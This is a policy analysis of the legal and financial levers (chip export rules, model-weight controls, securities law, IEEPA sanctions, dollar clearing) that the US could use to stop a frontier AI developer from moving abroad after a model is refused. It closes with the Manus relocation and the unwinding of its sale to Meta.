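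The bill's wording will matter if Congress takes it up again. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The House's *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as access by a "foreign person" through a network. That definition would not cover a San Francisco company renting servers in Virginia. If the company became a Singapore company, however, the definition could cover it, and BIS could then require a licence for the servers it was already renting.

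Officials would also need to know who the customers are. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. No final rule seems to have followed, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order on which the reporting requirement was based. This gap matters less for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose cloud providers know who they are, than for a new company that former staff set up under another name.

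#### The rule of November 2026

BIS has since regulated some renting without waiting for Congress. Its November rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies from China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. The rule still controls the chip, but the licence requirement now depends on who rents it. BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centers in third countries.

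Whether the rule applies depends on where the customer is headquartered. BIS had taken the same approach to sales in guidance on 31 May, which confirmed that a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it operates. A Chinese developer therefore can't get round the chip controls by opening an office in Singapore. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* explains that the licence requirement dates from November 2023.

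The rental rule changes little for an American developer whose model a US regulator has refused. The developer could still rent in Malaysia, because neither the United States nor Singapore is under a US arms embargo. But BIS could write a similar rule for data centers that train refused models. The November rule was open for public inspection for only three days before it took effect.

### Chips for the UAE, on conditions

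In July 2026, BIS loosened the chip controls for one country in a way that gives companies a reason to be American. In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), it keeps the licence requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE but exempts certain buyers:

- UAE government agencies, though not state-owned companies.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.
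- G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company, and its subsidiary Core42.

The exemption applies only if everyone who receives or uses the chips is on the list. Anthropic is not on it, but companies can apply to join, and the Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. In the meantime, Anthropic could presumably rent chips from Amazon in the UAE, since Amazon is an approved buyer and renting is not in itself an export.

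The exemption makes it easier for eight American companies to build compute outside the United States, where a later refusal would be harder to enforce. But it also gives them a reason to remain American. If OpenAI moved its headquarters to Abu Dhabi, it would no longer clearly fit a category meant for "U.S.-headquartered AI companies", and BIS could remove it from the list without a hearing. Removal would stop new shipments and make it unlawful to transfer the existing chips to an unapproved Emirati company without a licence, but it would not switch off the chips already running.

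G42's exemption expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If G42 and Core42 have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep their approval. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues) gives the deadline as 10 April, which is 270 days from the rule's publication on 14 July. The date in the rule is 270 days from 10 July, when it took effect.

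The rule does not define a US company. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* takes the term to mean a company headquartered in the United States. Meeting that definition would require much more than incorporating in Delaware, and it would put some of G42's managers and records within reach of American courts.

G42 may be preparing to meet at least part of the condition. Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report on 15 July that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors. Share sales alone would not move its headquarters, but they might help persuade BIS to renew its approval. In October, TradeArabia's *G42 and Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs sign MoUs* (2026) still described G42 as an Abu Dhabi company.

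Under the July and November rules, the same advanced chip can need a licence or not depending on who receives and uses it:

| Who receives and uses the chip | Place | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | UAE | No |
| Anthropic | UAE | Yes, unless BIS adds it to the list |
| Qualifying developer with a US headquarters | Malaysia or Singapore | No, but the exporter must report the shipment |
| The same developer after moving its headquarters to Singapore | Malaysia or Singapore | Yes |
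| G42 after 6 April 2027, if still Emirati | UAE | Yes, unless BIS renews its approval |

Even approved buyers remain subject to the EAR's separate limits on end uses and end users.

### Denying chips to countries with laxer laws

Both rules leave a developer free to look for a country with no approval law, as long as it can get a licence or keep its American headquarters. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026, would close off most of those countries. It would also halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers in the United States until Congress passed laws that, among other things, required federal approval of AI products before release.

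On its own, such a halt would push construction abroad. Section 4 is meant to prevent that by requiring the Commerce Secretary to prohibit exports, reexports and in-country transfers of chips and computers to or within any country without comparable laws, if they are for AI data centers or other large-scale training or use of AI. A developer that moved abroad would be unable to get new chips in a country without an approval law, and would need another regulator's approval in a country with one.

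A ban on countries would be easier to enforce than a ban on companies, because BIS would not need to identify the developer behind each purchase or show that a new company was really an old one. A host government would also know in advance what it would lose by attracting a developer that had been refused approval. Britain or the UAE might pass an approval law to keep its chip supply, which would help the United States spread its rules.

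But hardly any country could soon meet Sanders's standard. To count as comparable, a country's laws would also have to protect workers from losing their jobs, spread the industry's wealth, bar subsidies for data centers and let local communities reject them. Section 4 contains no waiver for allies and no licensing process, so it would cut off Britain and Japan along with countries that openly advertised lax rules. The countries cut off would have good reason to object, and some might turn to Chinese chips.

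The ban would also leave existing foreign data centers running, and it does not mention remote access. A company in an excluded country could keep renting chips installed before the law took effect. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has little chance of becoming law in this form. A narrower version that required only comparable approval laws would be much easier for allies to accept.

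### Sending the weights abroad

A developer could leave its chips behind and take only the model. The leading developers keep the size of their models secret, so suppose that one has five trillion parameters and stores each in two bytes. Its weights then take up 10 terabytes, which would fit on a single large storage drive. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, they would reach another continent in

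8 × 10^13 bits ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about two hours and 13 minutes.

To continue training, the developer would also want the optimiser state, a record of how each parameter has been changing. With a common training method, the complete file is about 14 bytes per parameter, or 70 terabytes in this case, and would take almost 16 hours to transfer. Large data centers often have much faster connections.

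A developer may not need to send the file, because companies that serve users around the world already keep copies of their models in several countries. Anthropic's have run in Amazon data centers in Frankfurt and Tokyo. Amazon controls those copies, so the US government can order Amazon to shut them down. In 2025, Anthropic limited how much data could leave its systems, to make theft slower and easier to notice. That helps against spies or a dishonest employee, but the company's managers could lift the limit.

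#### Does a US rule forbid it?

For a while, the United States restricted the export of model weights, at least on paper. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations, on the Commerce Control List. Developers needed a licence to send these weights to any destination, though Faegre Drinker (2025) notes exceptions for validated users and low-risk countries that met security conditions.

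The rule also addressed the rental of computing power indirectly. BIS warned cloud companies to be alert when they helped train a model covered by the control for a customer headquartered in a foreign country subject to the licence requirement. The rental itself might be lawful, but sending the finished weights to the customer could require a licence that BIS would refuse. This approach relied entirely on treating weights as a controlled item.

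Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would repeal the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. A year later, congressional audit agency GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in effect because nobody had completed the repeal. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters of model weights that they might still be liable, since the government has five years to bring a case.

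BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule in November 2026 as part of its new chip rule, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). The repeal appears to have also ended the general control on model weights. Unpublished weights can still come under the EAR as ordinary technology or software. A developer would need a licence to send them to Iran or to a company on the Entity List, or for use in a weapons programme, but would not normally need one to send them to its own office in Singapore.

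As of 5 December 2026, a San Francisco developer under no specific order could generally copy its weights to Singapore without a licence, so Redwood Research's essay overstates the law when it says that moving a developer's intellectual property abroad would be illegal. Its argument that the president could quickly make the transfer illegal, by changing the export controls or by using emergency powers over foreign transactions, is better supported. Officials have already shown with Anthropic that they can restrict a particular model within a day.

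A refusal that covered only release would not forbid the developer to store a copy of the weights in Singapore or train it further there. To keep the model in the country, officials would have to issue an export order with the refusal or before it. If they waited a week, the developer would have time to copy the weights many times. A later order could forbid employees to use a foreign copy and punish those who did, but it couldn't ensure that every copy had been deleted.

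Redwood Research also argues that the government would notice, because a highly capable model with no large training run behind it would look suspicious. That seems likely if the developer sells the model openly. But if the developer uses the model privately to help design a successor, outsiders may see nothing.

### Getting round the chip controls

#### Smuggling

Smugglers have moved a lot of chips to China despite the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in the previous year, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence consists mostly of court cases, news reports and sellers' advertisements.

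Even smuggling at the median rate would not sustain a frontier developer. If all the chips were H100s, smuggling in the equivalent of one gigawatt of recent hardware would take around seven years at that rate. Chinese buyers would also be competing for the same supply. Redwood Research adds that smugglers often work in batches of a few thousand, while a relocating developer would have to move millions of chips that it already tracks closely. The developer would also be famous, and every supplier would know that the US government was watching it.

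Still, 140,000 H100s could finish a single model if someone could gather them in one place with enough power. The training run of 10^27 operations that would take 12 weeks at the Malaysian site would take about 29 weeks on those chips. A group that had taken finished weights and only wanted to run the model for itself might need a few hundred chips or fewer, and export controls are unlikely to stop a purchase that small.

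#### Chinese chips

A developer could instead buy chips from Huawei, whose Ascend processors compete with Nvidia's. The head of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most would go to customers in China. Production has probably grown since, but Chinese developers want more chips than Huawei can supply.

BIS has also tried to make Chinese AI chips legally risky to use outside China. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* notes that BIS issued guidance on these chips alongside its May 2025 announcement. BIS thought companies had probably made certain Ascend chips using US technology without the necessary licence, so anyone using them, in any country, might be breaking US law. An American founder who had moved to Singapore could face charges in the US for training a model on them. Relying on these chips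 would also give China, which has its own rules on technology exports, some control over the developer's supply.

The United States has meanwhile become more willing to sell advanced chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. If Washington barred an American-founded developer in Singapore from buying the same chips, it would have to explain to Singapore why a Chinese company could buy them. It may well have an answer, but other governments would be less inclined to help enforce the ban.

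#### Chips already abroad

Revoking a licence does not disable a chip. A developer that owns a data center in the UAE can keep using it as long as the Emirati authorities supply power and no US order applies to the people running it. But the developer loses legal access to replacements, and often to the manufacturer's software updates and repairs.

A developer cut off from new chips would lose its existing ones gradually. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips, faulty chips caused 148 interruptions in 54 days, a rate equivalent to about 6% of the chips per year. Many of those chips would work again after a restart or repair, so a cluster without spares should lose fewer than that. The developer would feel the lack of newer chips sooner, because its competitors would keep buying them.

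Nvidia has developed software that can estimate where a chip is, and US officials want to use location checks against smuggling. These checks could show that someone had moved a rack from Malaysia to China. They would be less useful against a developer that never moves its chips, and they don't reveal which model a chip is running.

The United States can still put pressure on the owner of a data centre that a developer rents abroad. Suppose that a San Francisco company with a refused model sends its weights to Johor Bahru before any export order and rents DayOne's entire site there for 12 weeks. The chips are already in Malaysia, and the November rule does not cover the rental. But DayOne has its headquarters in Singapore, so it now needs US licences for the next advanced chips it brings into Malaysia. BIS could tell DayOne that hosting the refused model would count against its applications,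 and DayOne would have to decide whether 12 weeks of rent was worth the risk of losing those licences.

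## What hold do investors, stock exchanges and banks give a state?

Renting the whole Johor Bahru site for 12 weeks, long enough to finish one refused model, would provide about 685 million chip-hours. At $2 to $3 an hour for an H100, that would cost $1.4 billion to $2.1 billion, which the largest American developers could pay from their cash reserves. Staying at the frontier costs hundreds of times more over several years, and most of that money has come through American companies, exchanges and banks.

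### What the developers owe, and who pays

Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that by October 2026 Anthropic had committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, or as much as $750 billion counting leased chips. It owes much of this even if it uses less computing than planned. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion. Most of its customers pay by use and can leave at short notice, and in June it had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract.

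OpenAI has made similar commitments, totaling more than $665 billion for chips and data centers, according to a July report cited by Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. It also had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*.

Two of the leading American developers now have listed shares. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Shares Close 19% Higher After Historic $75 Billion IPO* (2026) notes that SpaceX bought xAI in February. SpaceX listed on Nasdaq on 12 June and was worth over $2 trillion after its first day of trading. It raised about $75 billion in what WAMC (2026) called the biggest initial public offering (IPO) in history. Anthropic broke that record five months later. It sold shares at $83, above the expected range, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according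 to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

Anthropic (2026) reported a public share sale of $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders received the rest. It raised another $26 billion by selling non-voting shares to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC. These companies supply AI developers with chips, memory or cloud services, and all of them need the US government's goodwill. If the government wanted them to stop funding a developer, it could threaten their export licences.

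OpenAI has found it harder to raise money. In September, investors offered to value it at $1.2 trillion, below the $1.5 trillion it thought it was worth (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). It has since cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion and now expects to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). It received the first $11 billion on 6 November.

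OpenAI's previous funding round, in March, raised $122 billion. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to invest $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). The remaining $12 billion came from smaller investors, among which The Paypers lists MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, and Singapore's Temasek.

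### What securities law lets a regulator do

A company that sells shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and cannot complete a sale until the filing takes effect. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October, and the SEC declared it effective on 18 November. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved of the shares, and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

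US law requires companies to give investors the facts, but leaves investors to decide whether the business is good or safe. Anthropic's share sale went ahead after the company told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages describe risks, including the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words on risk, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

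Some American states used to judge the merits of an investment as well. In 1980, Massachusetts stopped Apple from offering shares to residents because it thought they were too risky. Such reviews concerned financial risk, not dangerous products, and Congress ended them in 1996 for shares on the main national exchanges.

The SEC can halt an offering if the filing is misleading, and can suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten business days. Nasdaq can delist a company to protect investors and the public interest. An official might try to stretch these powers to punish a developer for training a refused model, but the developer could challenge that in court. Delisting also wouldn't take away the money the company had already raised.

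#### A refusal as news for investors

Securities law is more useful for finding out what a developer is doing. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important, and a regulator's refusal to approve the company's best new model would almost certainly be material. American law does not require companies to publish every material fact immediately, but Nasdaq's rules require them to disclose most of these facts promptly. A developer that told investors its next model was on schedule after a regulator had stopped it would risk a fraud case.

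The chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must also personally certify its quarterly reports. Willfully certifying a false one carries up to 20 years in prison. A prosecutor could use this law against executives who hid a forbidden training run from shareholders, even if Congress never passed a criminal law on AI.

A refusal would also lower the share price, making it more expensive to raise money and reducing the pay of staff who hold shares. The June order against Anthropic gives only a rough idea of how far the price would fall. Fortune (2026) treated the order as a risk to the coming share sale and quoted a cloud analyst who thought investors should have expected government intervention. The sale still succeeded in November, but the order had lasted only 18 days, so investors might react much more strongly to a permanent refusal.

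Public investors have little formal power over Anthropic, which limits a government's ability to discipline the company through them. Shareholders who wanted Anthropic to obey a government could sell their shares, but they could not outvote the founders, who hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that elects most of the board.

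#### Listing abroad

Suppose the developer moves its legal home to Singapore and lists in London, but most of its shareholders are still American. If most of its managers or assets also stay in the United States, any SEC reporting duties it has will be those of an American company. To qualify for the lighter rules for foreign companies, it would have to move more of the business. It might avoid regular SEC reports altogether by listing only in London and selling shares privately to large American institutions.

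Investors would lose some protection if an AI developer listed its shares abroad instead of in the United States. In 2010, the Supreme Court held that the main US law on securities fraud does not cover shares bought on foreign exchanges, which ended most private lawsuits over such purchases. Within weeks, Congress let the SEC and federal prosecutors bring fraud cases when significant steps in the fraud took place in the United States. A London listing would therefore give executives who work in San Francisco little protection from such cases.

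China's regulators can stop a Chinese company from listing abroad. Since March 2023, these companies have had to file with the securities regulator before listing, and they may not list if the authorities decide it would endanger national security. The rule can also cover a company legally based in the Cayman Islands if most of its business is in China. Officials can also act against a company after it lists. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York against Beijing's wishes. Two days later, Chinese officials opened a security review, and they soon ordered its app off Chinese app stores. Didi left the exchange the following year.

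### How a president could freeze a developer's money

The strongest American financial power comes from IEEPA, the 1977 emergency law. To use it, a president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and courts almost never question whether the threat is real. Redwood Research expects that frontier AI passing out of US control would count as such a threat. If a San Francisco developer were refused permission to train a model and trained it in Texas anyway, the president would find it harder to call the threat foreign.

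The president can then block property, but only if a foreign country or foreign national has some interest in it. Redwood Research argues that a relocation would almost certainly involve transactions with foreigners, such as renting a building in Singapore. The Treasury reads "interest" broadly. In 2001, it froze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Islamic charity incorporated in Illinois, and an appeals court let the freeze stand because foreigners were meant to benefit from the money.

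By the same reasoning, the stakes MGX and Temasek hold in OpenAI might expose it to a freeze even if it never moved abroad. But almost every large listed company has foreign shareholders, so that argument would let a president freeze nearly any of them. A court would probably look for a closer foreign connection, such as a new parent company in Singapore.

If the Treasury adds a developer to its sanctions list, American banks must freeze the developer's money and Americans must stop dealing with it. The developer still owns the money but cannot spend it without a licence. The freeze automatically covers any company in which the developer owns at least half. The Treasury does not normally ask a judge first, although in 2011 an appeals court held that it had needed a warrant to freeze the property of a charity in Oregon. A developer in California could also argue that the Treasury needed a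 warrant.

Anyone who willfully breaks the sanctions can be imprisoned for up to 20 years and fined up to $1 million. The Treasury can also impose civil penalties of up to twice the value of the transaction without proving intent. A bank that let a $10 billion transfer through could therefore owe $20 billion, so most banks would refuse a doubtful payment.

#### The exemption for information

IEEPA does not let a president block information or "informational materials", such as books, films and recordings, whatever their format. Judges relied partly on this exemption in 2020 when they stopped President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. A developer could argue that model weights are information too.

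No court appears to have decided whether model weights fall under the exemption for informational materials in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The argument that they do looks stronger for weights that anyone may download than for weights that a company keeps secret as valuable technology, and the exemption excludes some material covered by export controls. Redwood Research includes model weights among the things a president could block under IEEPA. That may go too far, though export law offers another way to restrict them. The exemption would not protect payments for chips, rent or salaries.

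#### The tariff ruling

In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The government had relied on a clause that lets the president "regulate" imports. The majority found that the clause did not include a power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress.

Redwood Research thinks the ruling leaves the blocking powers intact because tariffs are taxes, while a freeze is an outright restriction. The statute expressly lets the president block and prohibit transactions, which supports that reading. In dissent, Justice Kavanaugh complained that a president could now stop all imports from a country but not impose a one-dollar tariff on them.

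The ruling could still help a developer, because three of the six justices in the majority also wanted clearer permission from Congress before a president used the act for something so economically important. They might see stopping a trillion-dollar American company from leaving as another such case, especially if the foreign threat was mainly the departure itself.

### Limits on American investors abroad

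Presidents have already used IEEPA to control where Americans invest. A Treasury rule in force since January 2025 bars Americans from making certain investments in companies from China, Hong Kong or Macau that train AI models with more than 10^25 operations, and requires them to report such investments if the training uses more than 10^23. In December 2025, Congress put these controls in their own statute and extended them to other countries, including Russia and Iran.

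None of this would stop an American fund from backing a developer that had moved to Abu Dhabi, unless the developer had strong Chinese ties. Adding the UAE to the list would be awkward while Washington is approving chip sales there. Barring investment in that company alone would be easier.

In November 2020, President Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to forbid Americans to buy shares in companies the Pentagon linked to China's military. Two months later, the New York Stock Exchange delisted China Mobile and two other telecoms companies. The emergency order thus led to delistings that the SEC could not have ordered on the grounds that a company's products were dangerous. China Mobile recovered easily, keeping its Hong Kong listing and raising more than $7 billion in Shanghai a year later, but it was state-owned and had its home government's support.

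### Dollar payments

When a company in Abu Dhabi pays a supplier in Seoul in dollars, the money usually passes between accounts that their banks hold in New York. American law can apply to those accounts even if neither company has any other link to the United States. If the payer is on the sanctions list, the New York bank has to block the payment.

The threat also affects foreign banks' behaviour outside New York. In 2014, BNP Paribas of France pleaded guilty to moving dollars for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and agreed to pay almost $9 billion. It was one of the 22 banks that handled Anthropic's share sale, 12 of which have foreign parent companies. These banks would be reluctant to risk their American business for one relocated developer.

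Redwood Research says that a company leaving the United States would lose access to American banks and investors, and to essentially every major global bank. Moving abroad would not be enough to cause this, since many Singaporean companies hold accounts in New York. The government would have to put the developer on a sanctions list or convince banks that it might soon do so.

A developer on the US sanctions list could pay for some things in euros or UAE dirhams if its suppliers accepted them. Nvidia, as an American company, could not sell to it in any currency without a licence. The developer might be able to pay engineers in Abu Dhabi through a small local bank, but financing a gigawatt data center that way would be much harder, because the lenders and equipment makers would have their own American business to protect.

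### Does a first share sale tie a developer to New York?

Leicht made a different argument in March 2026, before any of the listings. Institutions wanted shares in an AI developer, and the first developer to list would attract the most eager buyers. If Anthropic moved to Europe, it would have to reassure investors again and then list on a weaker exchange, probably after OpenAI. A government would not need to block the move, because the company would lose too much by giving up its chance to list first.

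Analysts cited in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* also thought that listing first could be decisive, since there might not be enough investor demand for two huge share sales. Landymore reports that an investor in both companies later told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI was the biggest loser from Anthropic's listing, which gives this view some support.

But OpenAI had already cut its fundraising target by 6 November, almost two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. Investors had other reasons to doubt OpenAI, which had lowered its figure for annualised revenue by nearly $20 billion and was making large losses. SpaceX also listed before Anthropic, yet Anthropic raised more. Being first seems to have mattered less than having accounts that investors liked.

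The argument is now much weaker for Anthropic, which already has its money, than for OpenAI, which still has to list. Of the $50 billion that Amazon promised OpenAI in March, $35 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technical milestone. If a move abroad delayed the listing by a year, OpenAI could still be waiting for that money when its bills came due.

### How much money is available elsewhere

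Britain offered Anthropic a London listing, but no exchange outside the United States has handled a first share sale of this size:

| Share sales | Amount raised |
|---|---|
| Anthropic on Nasdaq, 2026 | $93.5 billion |
| SpaceX on Nasdaq, 2026 | $75 billion |
| All first share sales in Hong Kong, 2025 | About $37 billion |
| Saudi Aramco in Riyadh, 2019 | $29.4 billion |
| Glencore in London, 2011 | About $10 billion |

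Foreign investors can buy shares in New York, so the table measures exchanges better than it measures wealth. It does show how large a demand a developer would place on London's exchange. Anthropic alone raised over $180 billion in 2026, including a $65 billion private round in May. That total is around 90 times Mistral's record round of 2025. Hong Kong has more money than London, but a listing there would give Beijing leverage over the developer.

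Gulf governments are the most plausible replacement investors. Their largest funds together manage several trillion dollars, and the governments want AI companies in their own countries. But the funds cannot quickly sell most of what they own, and they hold much of their wealth in the United States. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, for example, has aimed to keep at least 45% of its portfolio in North America. Such a fund has reason to consult Washington before financing an American developer's move out of the country. MGX also contributed less than $12 billion to OpenAI's March round. Its participation shows that it will invest alongside Amazon and Nvidia, but not that it would replace them.

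SoftBank has put far more into OpenAI than MGX did in that round, but it also depends on American markets. In 2025, it sold its entire $5.8 billion stake in Nvidia while raising cash for AI investments. It would probably struggle to support a developer that American banks had dropped.

### Which money a developer could replace

Money already raised is the easiest asset for a company to move abroad, if it does so before a freeze. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash before the listing at $131 billion. The November sales added $117.6 billion, for a total of almost $250 billion before fees and later spending. At $30 billion a gigawatt, that would pay for about eight gigawatts of data centers, more than forecasters expected the company to be using by the end of 2026. The United States has no general limit on sending money abroad, so a company that was not under an order could transfer the money to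 a foreign bank within days. After a freeze, it could not use any money still in American accounts.

Anthropic would still be bound by its old cloud contracts, however. Courts generally refuse to collect another government's fines, but they do enforce ordinary debts. If Anthropic left Amazon with unpaid bills, Amazon could win a judgment in California and ask a Singapore court to enforce it. Anthropic might argue that a government order had made the contracts impossible to perform, but that would be a weak defense if it had left by choice.

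Customer revenue is harder to keep. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and $2.4 billion on serving customers. If the serving cost fell in line with sales, the company could lose about 30% of its revenue and still cover its computing costs. Losing the American market would probably reduce its revenue by more than that. If the United States only shut a developer out of its market, foreign customers could keep paying it, but sanctions would scare many of them off too.

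Data center debt is hard to move abroad because lenders often take particular chips or buildings as security. *Anthropic's S-1*, by Augment, a trading platform for private companies' shares, describes a reported chip lease of about $36 billion that bankers were spreading among several lenders. Lenders who finance chips in Texas will rarely let the borrower ship them to Abu Dhabi. A Gulf bank might finance new chips, but it would want to know that the US Bureau of Industry and Security would license their export and that the borrower could make its payments.

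Future share sales are the hardest to replace, because investors can refuse to buy without a government order. If OpenAI announced a move to Abu Dhabi now, it would still have to raise up to $9 billion for its current round, and the White House could discourage investors just by saying it was considering sanctions. A Gulf fund might cover the $9 billion but would be much less likely to take on the $665 billion of commitments that follow.

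## What happened when AI companies moved or were invited to?

No frontier developer has yet moved abroad because a government refused its model. The closest case is Manus, a much smaller AI company that moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and then sold itself to the American company Meta. Beijing ordered the parties to undo the sale, even though the seller, the buyer and most of the key staff were outside China. Manus was independent again eight months after the sale.

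### How Manus left China

The start-up Butterfly Effect began in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). In March 2025 it launched Manus, an AI agent that browses the web, writes reports and does other tasks with little supervision. That spring, the Silicon Valley investor Benchmark led a $75 million funding round that valued the company at about $500 million, The Information reported.

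The United States had just begun to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, and Semafor reported that the Treasury was looking into Benchmark's investment in Manus. Gordon (2026), in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, suggests that Manus may have moved to satisfy American regulators and to get Nvidia chips. If so, the company was trying to escape US rules on Chinese companies, and Beijing objected later.

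Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025. Chinese media reported that about 40 core engineers went there and that most of the other 80 or so employees in China lost their jobs. Manus also changed its shareholding and stopped serving users in China, according to the law firm Dacheng in *China's Regulatory Toolkit for Meta's Acquisition of Manus*. The company already had a Singapore entity, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., about two years before the move. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* gives the entity's registration number, which begins with 2023, the year of registration.

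Meta announced its purchase of Manus in December 2025, at a reported price of about $2 billion. Fortune's *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025) reported Meta's statement that Manus would have no continuing Chinese ownership. Meta also said that Manus would close its remaining operations in China.

### Beijing's review and the exit bans

In January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would check whether the acquisition of Manus complied with rules on export controls, technology trade and outbound investment, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). Most commentators had expected an argument about technology exports. Geopolitechs' *Is China’s technology export control really the only thing* noted that the mention of outbound investment was surprising because it meant officials might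 treat the company's move to Singapore itself as needing permission.

In March, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, summoned two of Manus's three founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Both lived in Singapore but attended. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

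Three unnamed people gave that account to the *Financial Times*. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the next day that he was not aware of any such ban. No Chinese authority appears to have confirmed the exit bans, though later reports treat them as fact and they fit Beijing's usual practice with people under investigation.

In a public, one-sentence order on 27 April, the Chinese office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and told the parties to revoke it, as Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reported. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, thinks this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under rules that took effect in 2021. Meta replied that the deal had complied fully with the law and that it expected "an appropriate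 resolution".

### How the sale came undone

The order came four months after the deal closed. By then, Manus staff had joined Meta's AI team and the investors had received their money. One of them, Benchmark, had passed its proceeds on to its own backers. Frank Aquila, a lawyer at Sullivan & Cromwell, told The Information that Meta would find it difficult to recover money from the investors.

Meta began by separating the two companies' operations. It cut Manus off from its internal data systems and told its own employees to stop using Manus for work, according to an internal memo seen by Bloomberg and described in *Meta is unwinding its $2 billion AI acquisition* (Tolomia, 2026). Some connections, such as the one to Meta's advertising tools, kept working.

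The founders explored buying the company back at the price Meta had paid, using about $1 billion from outside investors and some of their own money. By mid-June a group of the original investors was planning a $2 billion purchase instead, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In July, unnamed sources said Tencent might become the largest shareholder.

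On 1 September, Manus announced that it was independent again, with Xiao, Ji and the third founder, Zhang Tao, in charge. Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) cites people in the market who said that Tencent, ZhenFund, HongShan (HSG) and other former shareholders had paid Meta $2 billion, roughly the price of the original sale. The "unwinding" was therefore a second sale in financial terms, and Meta did not have to recover its money from Benchmark and the other sellers.

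The separation also affected users' data. Manus told certain users to save a copy of what they had produced since 29 December, the date of Meta's purchase, and to restore it after Manus had deleted the original. It said that regulations in particular jurisdictions required the deletion, but did not name them.

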